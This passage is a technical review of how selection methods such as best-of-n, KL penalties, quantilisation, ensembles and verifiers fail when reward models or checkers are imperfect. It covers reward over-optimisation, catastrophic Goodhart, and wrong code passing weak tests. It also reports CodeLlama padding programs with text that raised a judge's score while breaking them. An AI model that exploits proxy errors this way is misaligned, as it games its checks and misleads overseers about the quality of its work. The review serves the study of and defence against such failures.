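In one simulation, Khalaf and colleagues took 60,000 answers to a single prompt and made the proxy correct except among its highest scores, where higher-scoring answers were worse. Even when this affected only the top 5%, a tuned rule (soft best-of-n, described next) gave about 10% more true reward than plain best-of-n once n reached about 50. They also trained small proxies on a larger reward model's preferences, with noise in 25% of the labels. Where over-optimisation appeared, they avoided it by using trial and error to find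 a good n or a good softness setting.

### Penalising divergence

A KL penalty subtracts λ from the expected proxy score for each nat of divergence. As noted earlier, the best policy under such a penalty weights each answer by exp(S/λ), where S is its score. Nobody can sample from that policy exactly, because doing so requires a sum over every possible answer. *Soft best-of-n* approximates it. The program draws n answers and returns answer i with probability

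exp(S_i/λ) / (exp(S_1/λ) + … + exp(S_n/λ)).

If three answers score 2.0, 1.5 and 0, the program with λ = 0.5 returns them 72%, 27% and 1% of the time. With λ = 0.1 it returns the top-scoring answer 99% of the time, and with a very large λ it returns all three almost equally often.

For scores between 0 and 1, Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, prove that soft best-of-n has a KL divergence of at most

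log( n / (1 + (n − 1)e^(−1/λ)) ).

The divergence is never more than 1/λ nats, so with λ = 0.25, even a million answers cannot move the distribution more than 4 nats. Khalaf and colleagues propose a variant called best-of-Poisson, which has a single setting. It draws one plus a Poisson-distributed number of answers and returns the best. When the scores are percentile ranks, its divergence is within 0.007 nats of the lowest possible for the same average score.

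Aminian and colleagues tested soft best-of-n with a small language model on prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, and used another language model as the true judge. With a strong reward model, harmlessness rose well above the base level as n grew to 256. With a weak one, plain best-of-n got worse at large n. Softer selection reduced the decline, but scores stayed close to the base level under every selection rule.

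Their theory gives upper bounds on how far each rule falls short of the best possible answer. The bound for plain best-of-n depends on the reward model's worst error on any answer. The bound for soft best-of-n depends instead on an average error that gives extra weight to large errors, but it also adds a term λ log G, where the base model produces a best answer once in G draws. Plain best-of-n therefore has the better bound when the reward model has no error. This compares only the bounds, which can be loose. With λ = 0.05 and G = 1,000, the added term is 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas the actual loss with percentile scores and a large pool is about 0.05.

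A KL penalty does not remove the limit that the number of comparisons places on a reward model. When Aouad and colleagues repeated their experiments with exponential weights on 8,192 answers per prompt instead of best-of-n, the highest true reward grew just as slowly with the number of comparisons.

### Quantilisation and pessimism

In 2016 Jessica Taylor proposed *quantilisation*, which draws at random from the top-scoring fraction q of answers. With 100 answers and q = 0.1, the program picks one of the top ten at random. No answer's chance of selection is more than 1/q times its chance in a random draw from all the answers, so expected harm is at most 1/q times the base model's. Unlike the limit for best-of-n, this limit doesn't grow with the number of answers. In the junk example, quantilisation with q = 0.1 returns junk about 10% of the time, whether the pool holds a thousand answers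 or a million.

The guarantee is useful only if the base model is fairly safe. If one base answer in a million does serious harm, q = 0.1 keeps the rate to at most one in 100,000. If one in ten does, the guarantee allows every answer to do serious harm.

*Pessimism* starts from the size of the reward model's error. For any selection rule, let w be the factor by which it raises an answer's probability above the base model's. The rule's expected score is wrong by the average of w × (S − V) over the base model's answers, where V is true quality. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this average is at most √C × ε, where C is the average of w² and ε is the reward model's root-mean-square error on the base model's answers. Hence

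expected true quality ≥ expected score − √C × ε.

A pessimistic rule maximises the score minus a penalty on C. The solution gives each answer a weight w = max(0, (S − t)/b), where b sets the strength of the penalty and t is a threshold chosen so that the weights average one. An answer's weight therefore grows linearly with its score above the threshold, instead of exponentially.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, turn this into an algorithm by rejection sampling, which draws answers from the base model and accepts each with a probability that depends on its weight. They also prove that no method can do much better in the worst case, since for any algorithm there are cases in which it falls short of an achievable policy by at least ¼√C × ε, where C is now calculated for that better policy. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, ε is 0.05, and the better policy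 draws only from the best 1% of answers, so that C = 100. In the worst case, any algorithm then falls short by at least 0.125. The shortfall can exceed ε because a root-mean-square error of 0.05 over all answers allows an error of 0.5 on every answer in that 1%.

Plain best-of-n can match this limit only if n is well chosen and the base model meets a stricter condition on how often it produces good answers. Huang and colleagues prove that their pessimistic algorithm reaches the limit under the weaker condition and that drawing more answers does not eventually make it worse. With several base models, the accuracy of best-of-n on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, rose and then fell as n grew. The pessimistic algorithm's accuracy did not fall, because the algorithm stopped selecting for higher scores beyond some point.

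The table compares four rules, each tuned so that the average returned answer is at the 95th percentile of the proxy's ranking. It assumes a large pool and uses percentile ranks as scores. The last column is for the reward model that puts the 1% of junk at the top.

| Rule | KL (nats) | C | Largest w | Junk returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-19 | 1.997 | 9.8 | 19 | 17% |
| Soft best-of-n, λ = 0.05 | 1.996 | 10.0 | 20 | 18% |
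| Pessimism, t = 0.85 | 2.090 | 8.9 | 13.3 | 13% |
| Quantilisation, q = 0.1 | 2.303 | 10.0 | 10 | 10% |

Soft best-of-n has the lowest KL divergence but returns the most junk, while quantilisation has the highest and returns the least. KL divergence therefore poorly predicts the damage from a small class of badly overrated answers. The safest rule depends on where in the ranking the overrated answers are. If they fill the whole top tenth, quantilisation returns nothing else, while best-of-19 still returns a sound answer 14% of the time.

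### Heavy-tailed errors

Whether a KL penalty works depends on how common extreme errors are. The score is S = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a threshold x eventually shrinks more slowly than every exponential e^(−tx) with t > 0. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the base model's scores are heavy-tailed, policies can reach any average score with arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base model.

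The policy almost always copies the base model, but very occasionally returns an answer with an enormous score. Suppose a base answer scores above x with probability 1/x³. If the policy returns answers scoring above 1,000 with probability 1%, the average score rises by about 15, and the policy's KL divergence from the base model is 0.15 nats. If it instead returns answers scoring above 100,000 with probability 0.01%, the average rises by about as much, but the divergence is only 0.0024 nats. If the scores were Gaussian, a policy with a divergence of 0.0024 nats could raise the average by at most 0.07 standard deviations.

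Giving probability c/x to scores above x requires a KL divergence of roughly c/x times the logarithm of how rare those scores are. With an exponential tail, the logarithm grows in proportion to x, so the divergence stays near c. With a heavier tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than x, so the divergence shrinks towards zero as x grows. If true quality is light-tailed, a divergence this small can hardly change its average. The policy therefore gets a huge proxy reward and almost no true gain, which Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart. This part of their result holds even if the error depends on quality.

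If true quality V and error X are independent and both light-tailed, further optimisation keeps raising average true quality. The KL-penalised policy weights each answer by exp((V + X)/λ), which is exp(V/λ) × exp(X/λ). Because V and X are independent, the second factor doesn't affect the distribution of V, which is the same as it would be under a perfect reward model with the same λ. The error only adds to the divergence. As λ falls towards zero, average true quality rises without limit if quality has no upper limit.

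Kwa and colleagues prove a similar contrast for a search that accepts any answer scoring above a threshold. If the error is independent of quality and much heavier-tailed, raising the threshold eventually brings the average quality of accepted answers back to the base model's. A small example behaves similarly. Suppose quality is standard normal and the scores are exactly right, except that a random 1% of answers get between a thousand and a million extra points. The average quality of the chosen answer is then 1.50 for best-of-16, 1.23 for best-of-64, 0.22 for best-of-256 and almost zero for best-of-1,000. Soft best-of-n on the raw scores doesn't help at any ordinary λ, because it still picks the answer with the largest error. Quantilisation with q = 0.1 averages about 1.62 in any large pool, because nine tenths of the answers it draws from are there on quality. Independent error can therefore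 make a search no better than a blind draw but, as shown earlier, not worse.

### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

There is little direct evidence, and most of it points to light tails. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens (words or parts of words) with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The smaller model's scores looked roughly normal, as did Starling's scores for the Llama texts. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous.

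Sampling rarely reaches extreme scores, so they also ran an automated search for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The sequences it found scored only modestly better than ordinary answers and were extremely improbable under the Llama model. A policy that returned the best of them 1% of the time would diverge from Llama by 13.35 nats, about as much as best-of-1,700,000 sampling, and would raise the average reward by less than 0.03. The search covered a tiny fraction of the possible sequences, so it cannot rule out rare answers with huge scores. The scores also combine quality and error, so light-tailed scores only suggest light-tailed errors.

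A reward model with light-tailed errors can still be unsafe, because the errors may depend on quality. Kwa and colleagues think that such dependence probably explains why true reward fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments. In an example they give, quality is standard normal. Answers with quality between −1 and 1 get Gaussian noise with mean 0 and variance 4, and all other answers have zero error. At very high thresholds, nearly all the accepted answers are from the noisy group and have large positive errors. Their average quality approaches 1, not 0 as the paper states, because noisy answers with higher quality need less noise to pass the threshold. With either value, true quality stops improving even though the error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of quality.

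### Bounded scores

Limiting every score to a range from 0 to B removes heavy tails from the proxy. Under a KL penalty, no answer's probability can then rise by a factor of more than exp(B/λ), and the divergence cannot exceed B/λ. The limit must apply to each answer's score, because Kwa and colleagues note that limiting the average score has the opposite of the intended effect. Once the average is near its limit, the policy can improve its objective only by reducing the divergence.

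Transforming the scores doesn't change which answer plain best-of-n picks, as long as the transform preserves their order. A hard cap can change the pick because it makes all scores above the cap equal. If the program breaks ties at random and at least one answer reaches the cap, it picks at random among the answers that reach it, which amounts to quantilisation.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, tested caps on the reward in ARGS, a method that builds an answer one token at a time by adding a reward-model score to the base model's preference for each of the likeliest next tokens. ARGS doesn't choose among finished answers, so the results are only indirect evidence here. When they increased the weight on the reward, the average score rose, but GPT-4 (now an old model) judged the answers at least as good as the base model's less than 40% of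 the time. At the higher weights, caps of 5 and 2 lowered the average score but raised the share of answers that GPT-4 judged at least as good. With the cap at 2, the harmful pattern of rising scores and poor GPT-4 judgments did not appear at any weight they tried.

Caps can also discard useful information. In another comparison, the same reward model both guided and graded the answers, so it was correct by definition. The base model scored 2.95. Controlled decoding, a second token-by-token method, scored 3.10 without a cap and 2.96 with one, so the cap removed nearly all the gain. With ARGS, the cap made little difference (3.29 against 3.26). Wang and colleagues do better with a smooth step that gives nearly full reward to answers well above a threshold and nearly none to those well below it. With this step, the two methods scored 3.37 and 3.40. They also prove that under a KL penalty, if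 the original reward model is correct, the best bounded reward is a sharp step whose threshold for each prompt equals the average true reward that the resulting policy achieves.

They also added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the guiding score, while grading with the noiseless one. The results for ARGS were:

| Setting | Base model | Unbounded | Unbounded, noisy | Bounded step | Bounded step, noisy |
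|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.76 | 3.23 | 3.14 | 3.33 | 3.31 |
| Second | 2.95 | 3.26 | 3.31 | 3.40 | 3.40 |

Wang and colleagues attribute the stability of their method partly to the bound. But noise reduced the unbounded method's gain by only about a fifth in the first setting and not at all in the second, so there was little loss for a bound to prevent. This noise is independent and light-tailed, so in theory its effect should be mild. The GPT-4 comparison is better evidence for caps, because the harm there came from the reward model's own errors.

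A bound is also a mistake if the true reward itself has extreme values. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a program that trades shares, which would have no incentive to account for very large gains or losses if its reward were capped.

### Ensembles of reward models

An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models and combines the scores cautiously, for example by taking the lowest score or by subtracting a penalty for disagreement from the average. The search then selects an answer only if all the models rate it fairly highly. If each of three models independently overrates a random 1% of answers, all three overrate only one answer in a million.

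*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* tested both combinations in the gold-model set-up and found that they almost eliminated over-optimisation in best-of-n, with and without label noise. But the reward models in an ensemble usually learn from the same comparisons and often start from the same pretrained model. *Helping or Herding?* (Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues, 2023) found that ensembles reduced the exploitation of errors but did not end it, because the members shared some of their errors. Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately did better than those whose members differed only in the final stage of training. In the junk example, an ensemble helps only if at least one member gives the junk a low score.

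### Unrestrained optimisation and catastrophe

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies the case where nothing limits the optimisation. The agent knows its environment completely and takes whatever course of action maximises a fixed proxy reward over outcomes. It has far more options than a program choosing among 100 answers.

Marklund and colleagues compare two robots that are ignorant in different ways. One is controlled by an untrained neural network, so it falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The other is supremely capable but maximises an arbitrary reward, and might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold set between the performance of these two robots. They assume, without proving it, that arbitrary optimisation is much worse than doing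 nothing useful, and ask how much a designer must communicate to avoid catastrophe.

They conclude that the proxy must carry at least D/p bits of information about the true reward. A fully informed agent could bring about each outcome with some probability, averaged over possible environments, and p is the highest of these averages. D is the KL divergence, in bits, between two coin flips. One has a success probability equal to the safety threshold, and the other has one equal to the average true reward under arbitrary optimisation plus half its standard deviation. If the threshold is 0.5 and the other probability is 0.01, D is 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the proxy then needs at least 2.3 million bits. The label on a pairwise comparison carries at most one bit, so this would take at least 2.3 million comparisons.

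A simple case shows why. Suppose all outcomes are divided into a million groups, only one of which will turn out to be attainable, and the designer must choose the proxy before anyone knows which one. The proxy then has to rank a safe outcome first in nearly every group, and the designer has to supply information for each group separately.

This depends on the strong assumption that true rewards are independent across outcomes, so learning that one outcome is bad reveals nothing about any other. A second theorem allows for known clusters of outcomes that share the same reward, and p is now the chance of reaching a cluster. Marklund and colleagues argue that p would stay small because similar outcomes tend to be attainable together. But human preferences generalise across very different situations. For example, people who run a power grid dislike nearly all blackouts, whatever the cause. If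 a few broad clusters capture most of what matters and the agent can usually reach any of them, p is close to 1 and the bound falls to a few bits. Under this theorem, the danger therefore depends on how far preferences generalise, which nobody has measured.

A third theorem supports restraint. However few bits the designer can send, some proxy and some strength of KL penalty let the agent do better than the best uninformed policy, provided that the policies tied for best in advance sometimes differ in true value. The theorem doesn't show that every flawed proxy has a penalty strength that works, or how to find it. It also doesn't cover a reward that the designer keeps correcting while the agent acts, an approach Marklund and colleagues suggest for reducing risk without limiting capability.

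### What each rule requires and costs

With a perfect reward model and normally distributed quality, the best of 100 samples is on average 2.51 standard deviations better than a single random sample. Every limit on selection gives up some of that gain or has some other drawback.

| Rule | What the user must know | Cost if the reward model is right |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller n | Roughly where true quality peaks | Best-of-16 is worth 1.77 instead of 2.51 |
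| KL penalty or soft best-of-n | A suitable λ for the scale of the scores, and that errors are not heavy-tailed | About λ, if scores are percentile ranks |
| Quantilisation | How much harm the base model does on average | A random pick from the top ten of 100 is worth about 1.73 |
| Pessimism | The reward model's typical error, and how often the base model gives good answers | Extra answers eventually stop helping |
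| Tuned hedging | True scores for a sample of answers | Collecting those true scores |
| Ensemble | That its members make different errors | Training and running several models |
| Bounded scores | The score above which differences stop being meaningful | Those differences no longer affect the choice |

Most of this knowledge concerns true quality near the top of the proxy's ranking, and a random sample contains few answers from there. In the junk example, a developer who gets true scores for 100 random answers has a 37% chance of seeing no junk. If the developer instead draws 10,000 answers and gets true scores for the 100 that the proxy ranks highest, nearly all of those 100 will be junk.

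## Checkers with known error rates: when using one is worse than not

Many tasks, such as an arithmetic problem, a database query or a bug fix, have answers that are either right or wrong. For these tasks, a verifier can act as a checker that accepts or rejects each answer instead of ranking them. Two rates describe its errors. The true positive rate, t, is the share of right answers it accepts, and the false positive rate, f, is the share of wrong answers it accepts. Together with the base model's accuracy, p, these rates determine whether the checker is worth using.

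### The accuracy of accepted answers

Of all the base model's answers, a share pt is right and passes the checker, and a share (1 − p)f is wrong and passes anyway. An accepted answer is therefore right with probability

pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

Suppose the base model is right 20% of the time and the checker accepts 90% of right answers. If the checker also accepts 30% of wrong ones, then out of 100 answers it accepts 18 right and 24 wrong, so 43% of accepted answers are right. If it instead accepts 90% of wrong answers, it accepts 18 right and 72 wrong, so 20% of accepted answers are right, the same as with no checker. A checker that accepts 60% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones accepts 12 right and 72 wrong. Only 14% of accepted answers are then right, so the program would do better to return its first answer unchecked.

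The same formula is simpler in terms of odds. If A is the accuracy of accepted answers, then

A/(1 − A) = p/(1 − p) × t/f.

The checker multiplies the odds of a right answer by t/f, so it helps exactly when t exceeds f, whatever the value of p.

The accuracy of the accepted answers still depends heavily on p. A checker with t = 0.9 and f = 0.05 multiplies the odds that an answer is right by 18. If the base model is right 20% of the time, 82% of the accepted answers are right, but on questions where it is right only 1% of the time, just 15% are.

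### What more samples can do

A program can keep drawing answers and return one that passes. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) derives the probability that a program returns a right answer if it draws n answers, picks at random among those that pass, and returns nothing if none do. Let s = pt + (1 − p)f be the chance that any one answer passes. The probability is

A × (1 − (1 − s)ⁿ).

The second factor is the chance that at least one answer passes. It rises towards 1 as n grows, but A stays the same, so A is a ceiling. With p = 0.2, t = 0.9 and f = 0.3, the figures are:

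| Samples | At least one answer is right | Program returns a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 18% |
| 2 | 36% | 28% |
| 4 | 59% | 38% |
| 8 | 83% | 42% |
| 16 | 97% | 43% |

After eight samples the program gains almost nothing. With the same t, the checker would need an f of 2.5% to get to 90% and about 0.2% to get to 99%.

A checker can also do harm by rejecting right answers. In the first row, checking a single answer lowers accuracy from 20% to 18%, even though t is three times f, because the program has no other answer to return when the checker rejects a right one. Iyengar found a larger loss on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source software. An AI agent fixed 32.5% of the bugs with one attempt each, but discarding the patches that a language model rated below 0.5 reduced this to 25.1%. Iyengar's planning method, which chooses settings from a small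 labelled sample, used no checker for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two and a stricter one for four or more. A program can avoid this loss by returning a rejected answer when nothing passes, but that is sensible only if a wrong answer is no worse than none.

A majority vote among several judges should lower f if their errors are independent. If three such judges each have t = 0.9 and f = 0.3, their majority has t = 0.97 and f = 0.22, which raises the ceiling in the example from 43% to 53%. Real judges, however, share mistakes. Iyengar analysed the verdicts of eight language-model judges on a Llama model's answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. A judge picked at random accepted 93% of right answers and 51% of wrong ones. The majority of nine such calls accepted slightly more of both, 95.5% and 53.4%, so t/f fell from 1.84 to 1.79. A third of the wrong answers were each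 accepted by at least six of the eight judges, and a majority vote makes such shared mistakes more certain. These rates pool easy and hard problems. When Iyengar calculated the ceiling separately for each problem, the average stayed at about 72%, so the extra calls neither helped nor hurt.

The same approach worked on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. With nine calls, the checker accepted wrong answers a quarter less often and right answers 7% more often. Final accuracy rose by 1.2 percentage points with four sampled answers and by 4.8 points with 64.

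### Graded scores and the ROC curve

Many checkers produce a score, and a threshold turns it into a verdict. Lowering the threshold lets through more right answers but also more wrong ones. The *receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve* plots t against f for every possible threshold. It runs from the bottom left corner, where nothing passes, to the top right, where everything does. An uninformative score gives the diagonal, t = f. The area under the curve is the probability that a random right answer outscores a random wrong one, which is also the checker's accuracy on pairs that contain one of each.

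Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) proved in *ROC-n-reroll* that, for any single question, the ROC curve and p fully determine the accuracy of best-of-n and of the simplest form of rejection sampling. This form of rejection sampling draws answers until one scores above a threshold, then returns that answer.

Rejection sampling has the accuracy A from the formula above, with t and f taken from the chosen point on the curve, and needs 1/s samples on average. For best-of-n, take a wrong answer that a share F of the other wrong answers outscore, and write T(F) for the height of the curve at F. The wrong answer wins if the other n − 1 answers all score lower, and each of them does so with probability

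ψ(F) = (1 − p)(1 − F) + p(1 − T(F)).

There are n(1 − p) wrong answers on average, and their values of F are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The accuracy of best-of-n is therefore

1 − n(1 − p) ∫ ψ(F)ⁿ⁻¹ dF,

where the integral runs from 0 to 1. For n = 2, the gain over a single draw simplifies to 2p(1 − p) × (area − ½), so choosing the better-scoring of two answers does harm exactly when the area under the curve is below one half.

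Dorner and colleagues also proved that rejection sampling is at least as accurate as best-of-n for the same average number of samples if the ROC curve is concave. A concave curve gets steadily flatter from left to right, so a higher score always means a higher chance of being right. The table compares the two methods on an invented curve, T(F) = 1 − (1 − F)⁴, with p = 0.2.

| Average samples | Rejection sampling | Best-of-n |
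|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 2 | 35.0% | 29.6% |
| 8 | 46.9% | 43.9% |
| 64 | 49.6% | 49.3% |
| Unlimited | 50.0% | 50.0% |

Rejection sampling does better than best-of-n, which always draws all n samples, because it stops as soon as it has a high-scoring answer and saves samples for when the first few score badly. In practice, though, nobody knows in advance how many samples a question will need, and drawing them in parallel gives up some of the saving.

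Both methods approach the same limit. If g is the slope of the ROC curve at the bottom left corner, the limit is

gp / (gp + 1 − p).

This is the earlier formula with g in place of t/f. The slope measures how much more common the very highest scores are among right answers than among wrong ones. If g is below 1, a large enough search does worse than no checker. If some right answers outscore every wrong one, the limit is 100%. The reward model from the earlier example ranks almost everything correctly but puts junk at the top. The area under its curve is close to 1, but the slope is zero, so its limit is 0%. Dorner and colleagues showed that with a concave curve the accuracy of best-of-n never falls as n grows, so when answers are simply right or wrong, over-optimisation requires a non-concave curve like this one.

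Results from a small search give almost no information about this limit, because they depend mostly on other parts of the curve. For example, three different checkers for a base model with p = 0.2 can all have an area under the curve of 0.8. With the first, a fifth of the wrong answers outscore all the right ones, which outscore the remaining wrong ones. The second has the curve from the table above. With the third, 60% of right answers outscore every wrong answer, and the other 40% score no better than wrong answers.

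| Checker | Best-of-2 | Best-of-16 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 29.6% | 6% | 0% |
| Second | 29.6% | 47% | 50% |
| Third | 29.6% | 88% | 100% |

Dorner and colleagues proved a stronger version. For any checker whose limit is below 100%, and for any n, there are two other checkers with nearly identical results up to n, but one has a limit of 0% and the other a limit of 100%. Assuming the curve is concave rules out the fall to 0% but not the rise to 100%.

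They tested the theory with Qwen and Llama models as both base models and checkers. The checkers reasoned about each answer and then graded it from 0 to 10, usually five times, and the score was the average grade. The researchers drew 1,000 answers to each of a few GSM8K questions, estimated the ROC curves and compared the predicted accuracies with those of simulated searches. The prediction errors were below one percentage point even where they were most visible. The test was undemanding, since the same 1,000 answers were used for both the curves and the simulations. On one question, best-of-n had almost the same accuracy with every checker up to n = 3, after which the accuracies diverged.

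The theorems cover single questions, but the full test sets of GSM8K and MATH500 showed the same pattern. With a 1.7-billion-parameter base model, rejection sampling was ahead of best-of-n at small budgets, and best-of-n caught up at larger ones. Rejection sampling had this early lead even though it was capped at 25 samples, after which it returned nothing and the researchers counted the question as wrong. On GSM8K, checkers with 4 billion and 32 billion parameters gave equal results at low budgets and differed only at larger ones, so a low-budget pilot test would not have shown a developer which was better.

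### Code that passes incomplete tests

Programmers check code by running it on examples with known results, called unit tests. A correct program passes a fair set of tests, so t is close to 1, but a wrong program can also pass if the tests miss its mistake. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied this with HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming tasks. They used the original tests as the checker and much larger test sets, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, to determine whether a program was correct. In one task, the program had to return the positive numbers in a list. A program that wrongly turned decimals into whole numbers passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

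Among programs that passed the original tests, those written by weaker models were more often wrong, which limits the accuracy a weak model can reach by trying repeatedly. If only 80% of its passing programs are correct, it can never match a stronger model that is right 85% of the time on its first attempt. For several models in the study, this limit was below the single-attempt accuracy of GPT-4o, the strongest model tested and now an old one. Most of the effect came from a minority of tasks with poor tests.

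Iyengar reanalysed these programs and found that 1.5% of the wrong HumanEval programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, passed the tests, compared with 31% of those written by GPT-4o. This finding and the apparently opposite one by Stroebl and colleagues are both correct, because Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of passing programs that are wrong (1 − A), while Iyengar measured the share of wrong programs that pass (f). Suppose the weak model is right 10% of the time and the strong one 85%. With t = 1, the formula gives A = 88% for the weak model and 95% for the strong one. The strong model's wrong programs pass far more often, probably because their mistakes are subtler, but it writes so few of them that its passing programs are still more reliable.

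So a checker's false-positive rate f depends on the base model, and a developer has to measure it again whenever that model changes. Adjusting the threshold can correct for this with reward models, but unit tests have no threshold to adjust. Iyengar compared two Llama models using 19 reward models. At a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 passed the stronger model's wrong answers more often than the weaker model's. When the threshold was set separately for each Llama model so that 90% of its right answers passed, only 9 did.

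Stroebl and colleagues then asked how many attempts are worthwhile if a wrong program does damage. They gave a correct program a value of 1, a wrong one −c, and no program 0. Returning a passing program is better than returning none only if A exceeds c/(1 + c), which is 80% for c = 4. On a single task, either more attempts always help or it is best to make none. Over a mixture of tasks, the best number can fall in between. Suppose a model solves half of the tasks with probability 0.5 per attempt and never solves the others, with t = 1, f = 0.02 and c = 4. The average value is 0.19 with one attempt, peaks at 0.28 with three, and is negative from thirteen onwards. By then the model has solved nearly all the tasks it can, and further attempts mostly find wrong programs that happen to pass. With c = 4, the best number of attempts on HumanEval was five or fewer for all four models whose curves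 the study compared, even with no penalty for computation.

Later work found the same weakness in tests for larger programs. *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes a method for strengthening the tests in SWE-bench. The method first adds tests for code that a patch affects but the old tests never run. It then generates plausible but wrong patches that pass the existing tests, and adds tests to catch them. According to the review *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), the strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed before, about 20%.

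Stricter tests can also reject correct patches. The test developers inspected all 500 tasks and found 53 where an added test required a detail of the reference solution that a correct patch need not share. They revised or removed those tests. In the formula, stricter tests lower f but may also lower t. If f falls from 0.2 to 0.05 while t falls from 1 to 0.8, the ceiling for a model with p = 0.2 rises from 56% to 80%. But the chance of returning a correct patch from a single attempt falls from 20% to 16%, so the stricter tests help only with repeated attempts.

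### An experiment with inverted scores

In *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, Chen, White and colleagues (2024) built a simulated judge whose accuracy they could set, to find out how accurate a judge must be before it helps a search. The base model, CodeLlama-13B, which is now several generations old, wrote SQL database queries for questions from two datasets, Spider and Bird, and Python programs for GSM8K maths problems. An oracle that knew the correct result gave each program a score s between 0 and 1. For SQL, s measured the overlap between the first five rows of the program's output and the correct output. For maths, s was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The simulated judge returned s with probability τ and 1 − s otherwise.

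The researchers compared three ways of using this judge. Best-of-n, which they call re-ranking, chose among a few complete programs. Iterative correction revised a complete program for up to ten rounds. Tree search built a program one step at a time and scored each step by completing the program several times and taking the highest score.

At τ = 0.8 or below, tree search consistently did worse than the other two methods. It improved sharply at 0.9 and began to lead, but took at least 10 to 20 times as long. Iterative correction was usually indistinguishable from best-of-n until the judge was perfect. On the SQL tasks, all three methods needed τ of about 0.8 to beat greedy decoding, which uses no judge and picks the most probable next token at each step.

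Inverting scores adds a bias against quality, not zero-mean noise. In the maths task, inversion can only lower the score of a right answer and only raise that of a wrong one, so the average error is −(1 − τ) for right answers and +(1 − τ) for wrong ones (in the notation above, t = τ and f = 1 − τ). Zero-mean noise would leave the gap between their average scores unchanged, but inversion shrinks it from 1 to 2τ − 1 and reverses it when τ is below 0.5. A judge with τ = 0.4 therefore makes best-of-n worse than a blind draw, which independent noise cannot do. In the SQL tasks, the size of the error also depends on quality. Inversion leaves the score of a query with half the correct output at 0.5 but gives a completely wrong query a perfect score. The thresholds of 0.8 and 0.9 therefore apply to this kind of error and do not measure how much noise a search can tolerate.

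Any τ above 0.5 makes t larger than f, but the search needed 0.8, probably because the baseline was greedy decoding. Greedy decoding was right on 62.3% of the Spider questions, while best-of-n with a real judge that ranked 58% of pairs correctly reached only 57.5%. A judge that weak is close to picking at random, which suggests that a random sample from CodeLlama was worse than its greedy answer and that the judge had to make up the difference before the search could beat greedy decoding.

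Tree search needs a better judge because it takes the highest of several scores before each decision. If five completions of a wrong step are all worthless, the chance that inversion gives at least one of them a perfect score is 67% at τ = 0.8 and 41% at τ = 0.9. The search then tends to continue from that step instead of the others. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* describes how, more generally, errors that look harmless in a single score can build up during generation and ruin the result.

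Chen and colleagues also tested real judges, with these results on Spider:

| Judge | Pairs ranked correctly | Best-of-n | Iterative correction | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No judge (greedy decoding) | – | 62.3% | – | – |
| Fine-tuned CodeLlama | 69.7% | 61.5% | 51.7% | 56.0% |
| Fine-tuned CodeLlama, shown the query's output | 88.5% | 70.3% | 68.0% | 67.5% |
| GPT-3.5, shown the query's output | 90.0% | 67.0% | 67.5% | 66.0% |
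| Perfect oracle | 100% | 71.0% | 76.0% | 76.2% |

With the first judge, every method did worse than using no judge. When the researchers ran each query, rejected those that crashed and showed the judge the output, all three methods did better than greedy decoding. But tree search was still not the best method when the judge was 90% accurate, so the threshold from the simulation did not hold even for real judges in the same study. One reason may be that the researchers measured the judges' accuracy on a fixed set of programs, while each search produces new ones.

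The worst result came from iterative correction on GSM8K, with CodeLlama judging its own programs. Greedy decoding solved 39.4% of the problems, while iterative correction solved 10.2%. When asked to fix a program, CodeLlama often copied it and added explanations in ordinary English. The explanations shared words with the problem, which raised the score the judge gave, but they stopped the program from running. Rejecting programs that would not run, and showing the judge the output of the others, raised iterative correction's accuracy to 42.2%.

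### Stronger judges in 2025 and 2026

In later tests, the accuracy needed to beat an unguided model was closer to 50% than to 80%. In *ToolPRMBench*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2026) collected 984 decisions by AI agents that use software tools, each with a right and a wrong next action, and measured how often various judges preferred the right one. They then used judges to guide best-of-8 searches on two of the underlying benchmarks. More accurate judges gave larger gains, and those below 50% often made results worse. This roughly matches the ROC analysis, which puts the boundary at exactly one half for n = 2. The error types, tasks and baselines differ from those in the 2024 experiment, so the lower figure does not show that searches have become more tolerant of errors.

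Current judges can have a good average and still fall below even this lower bar on some kinds of task. GPT-5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all from 2025, averaged between 73% and 75% over the four parts of the test. On the part drawn from BFCL, a benchmark of function calls, they scored only 44%, 46% and 41%, which is worse than a coin flip. A much smaller model trained for this kind of judging scored 86% on that part, though its training data included other examples from BFCL.

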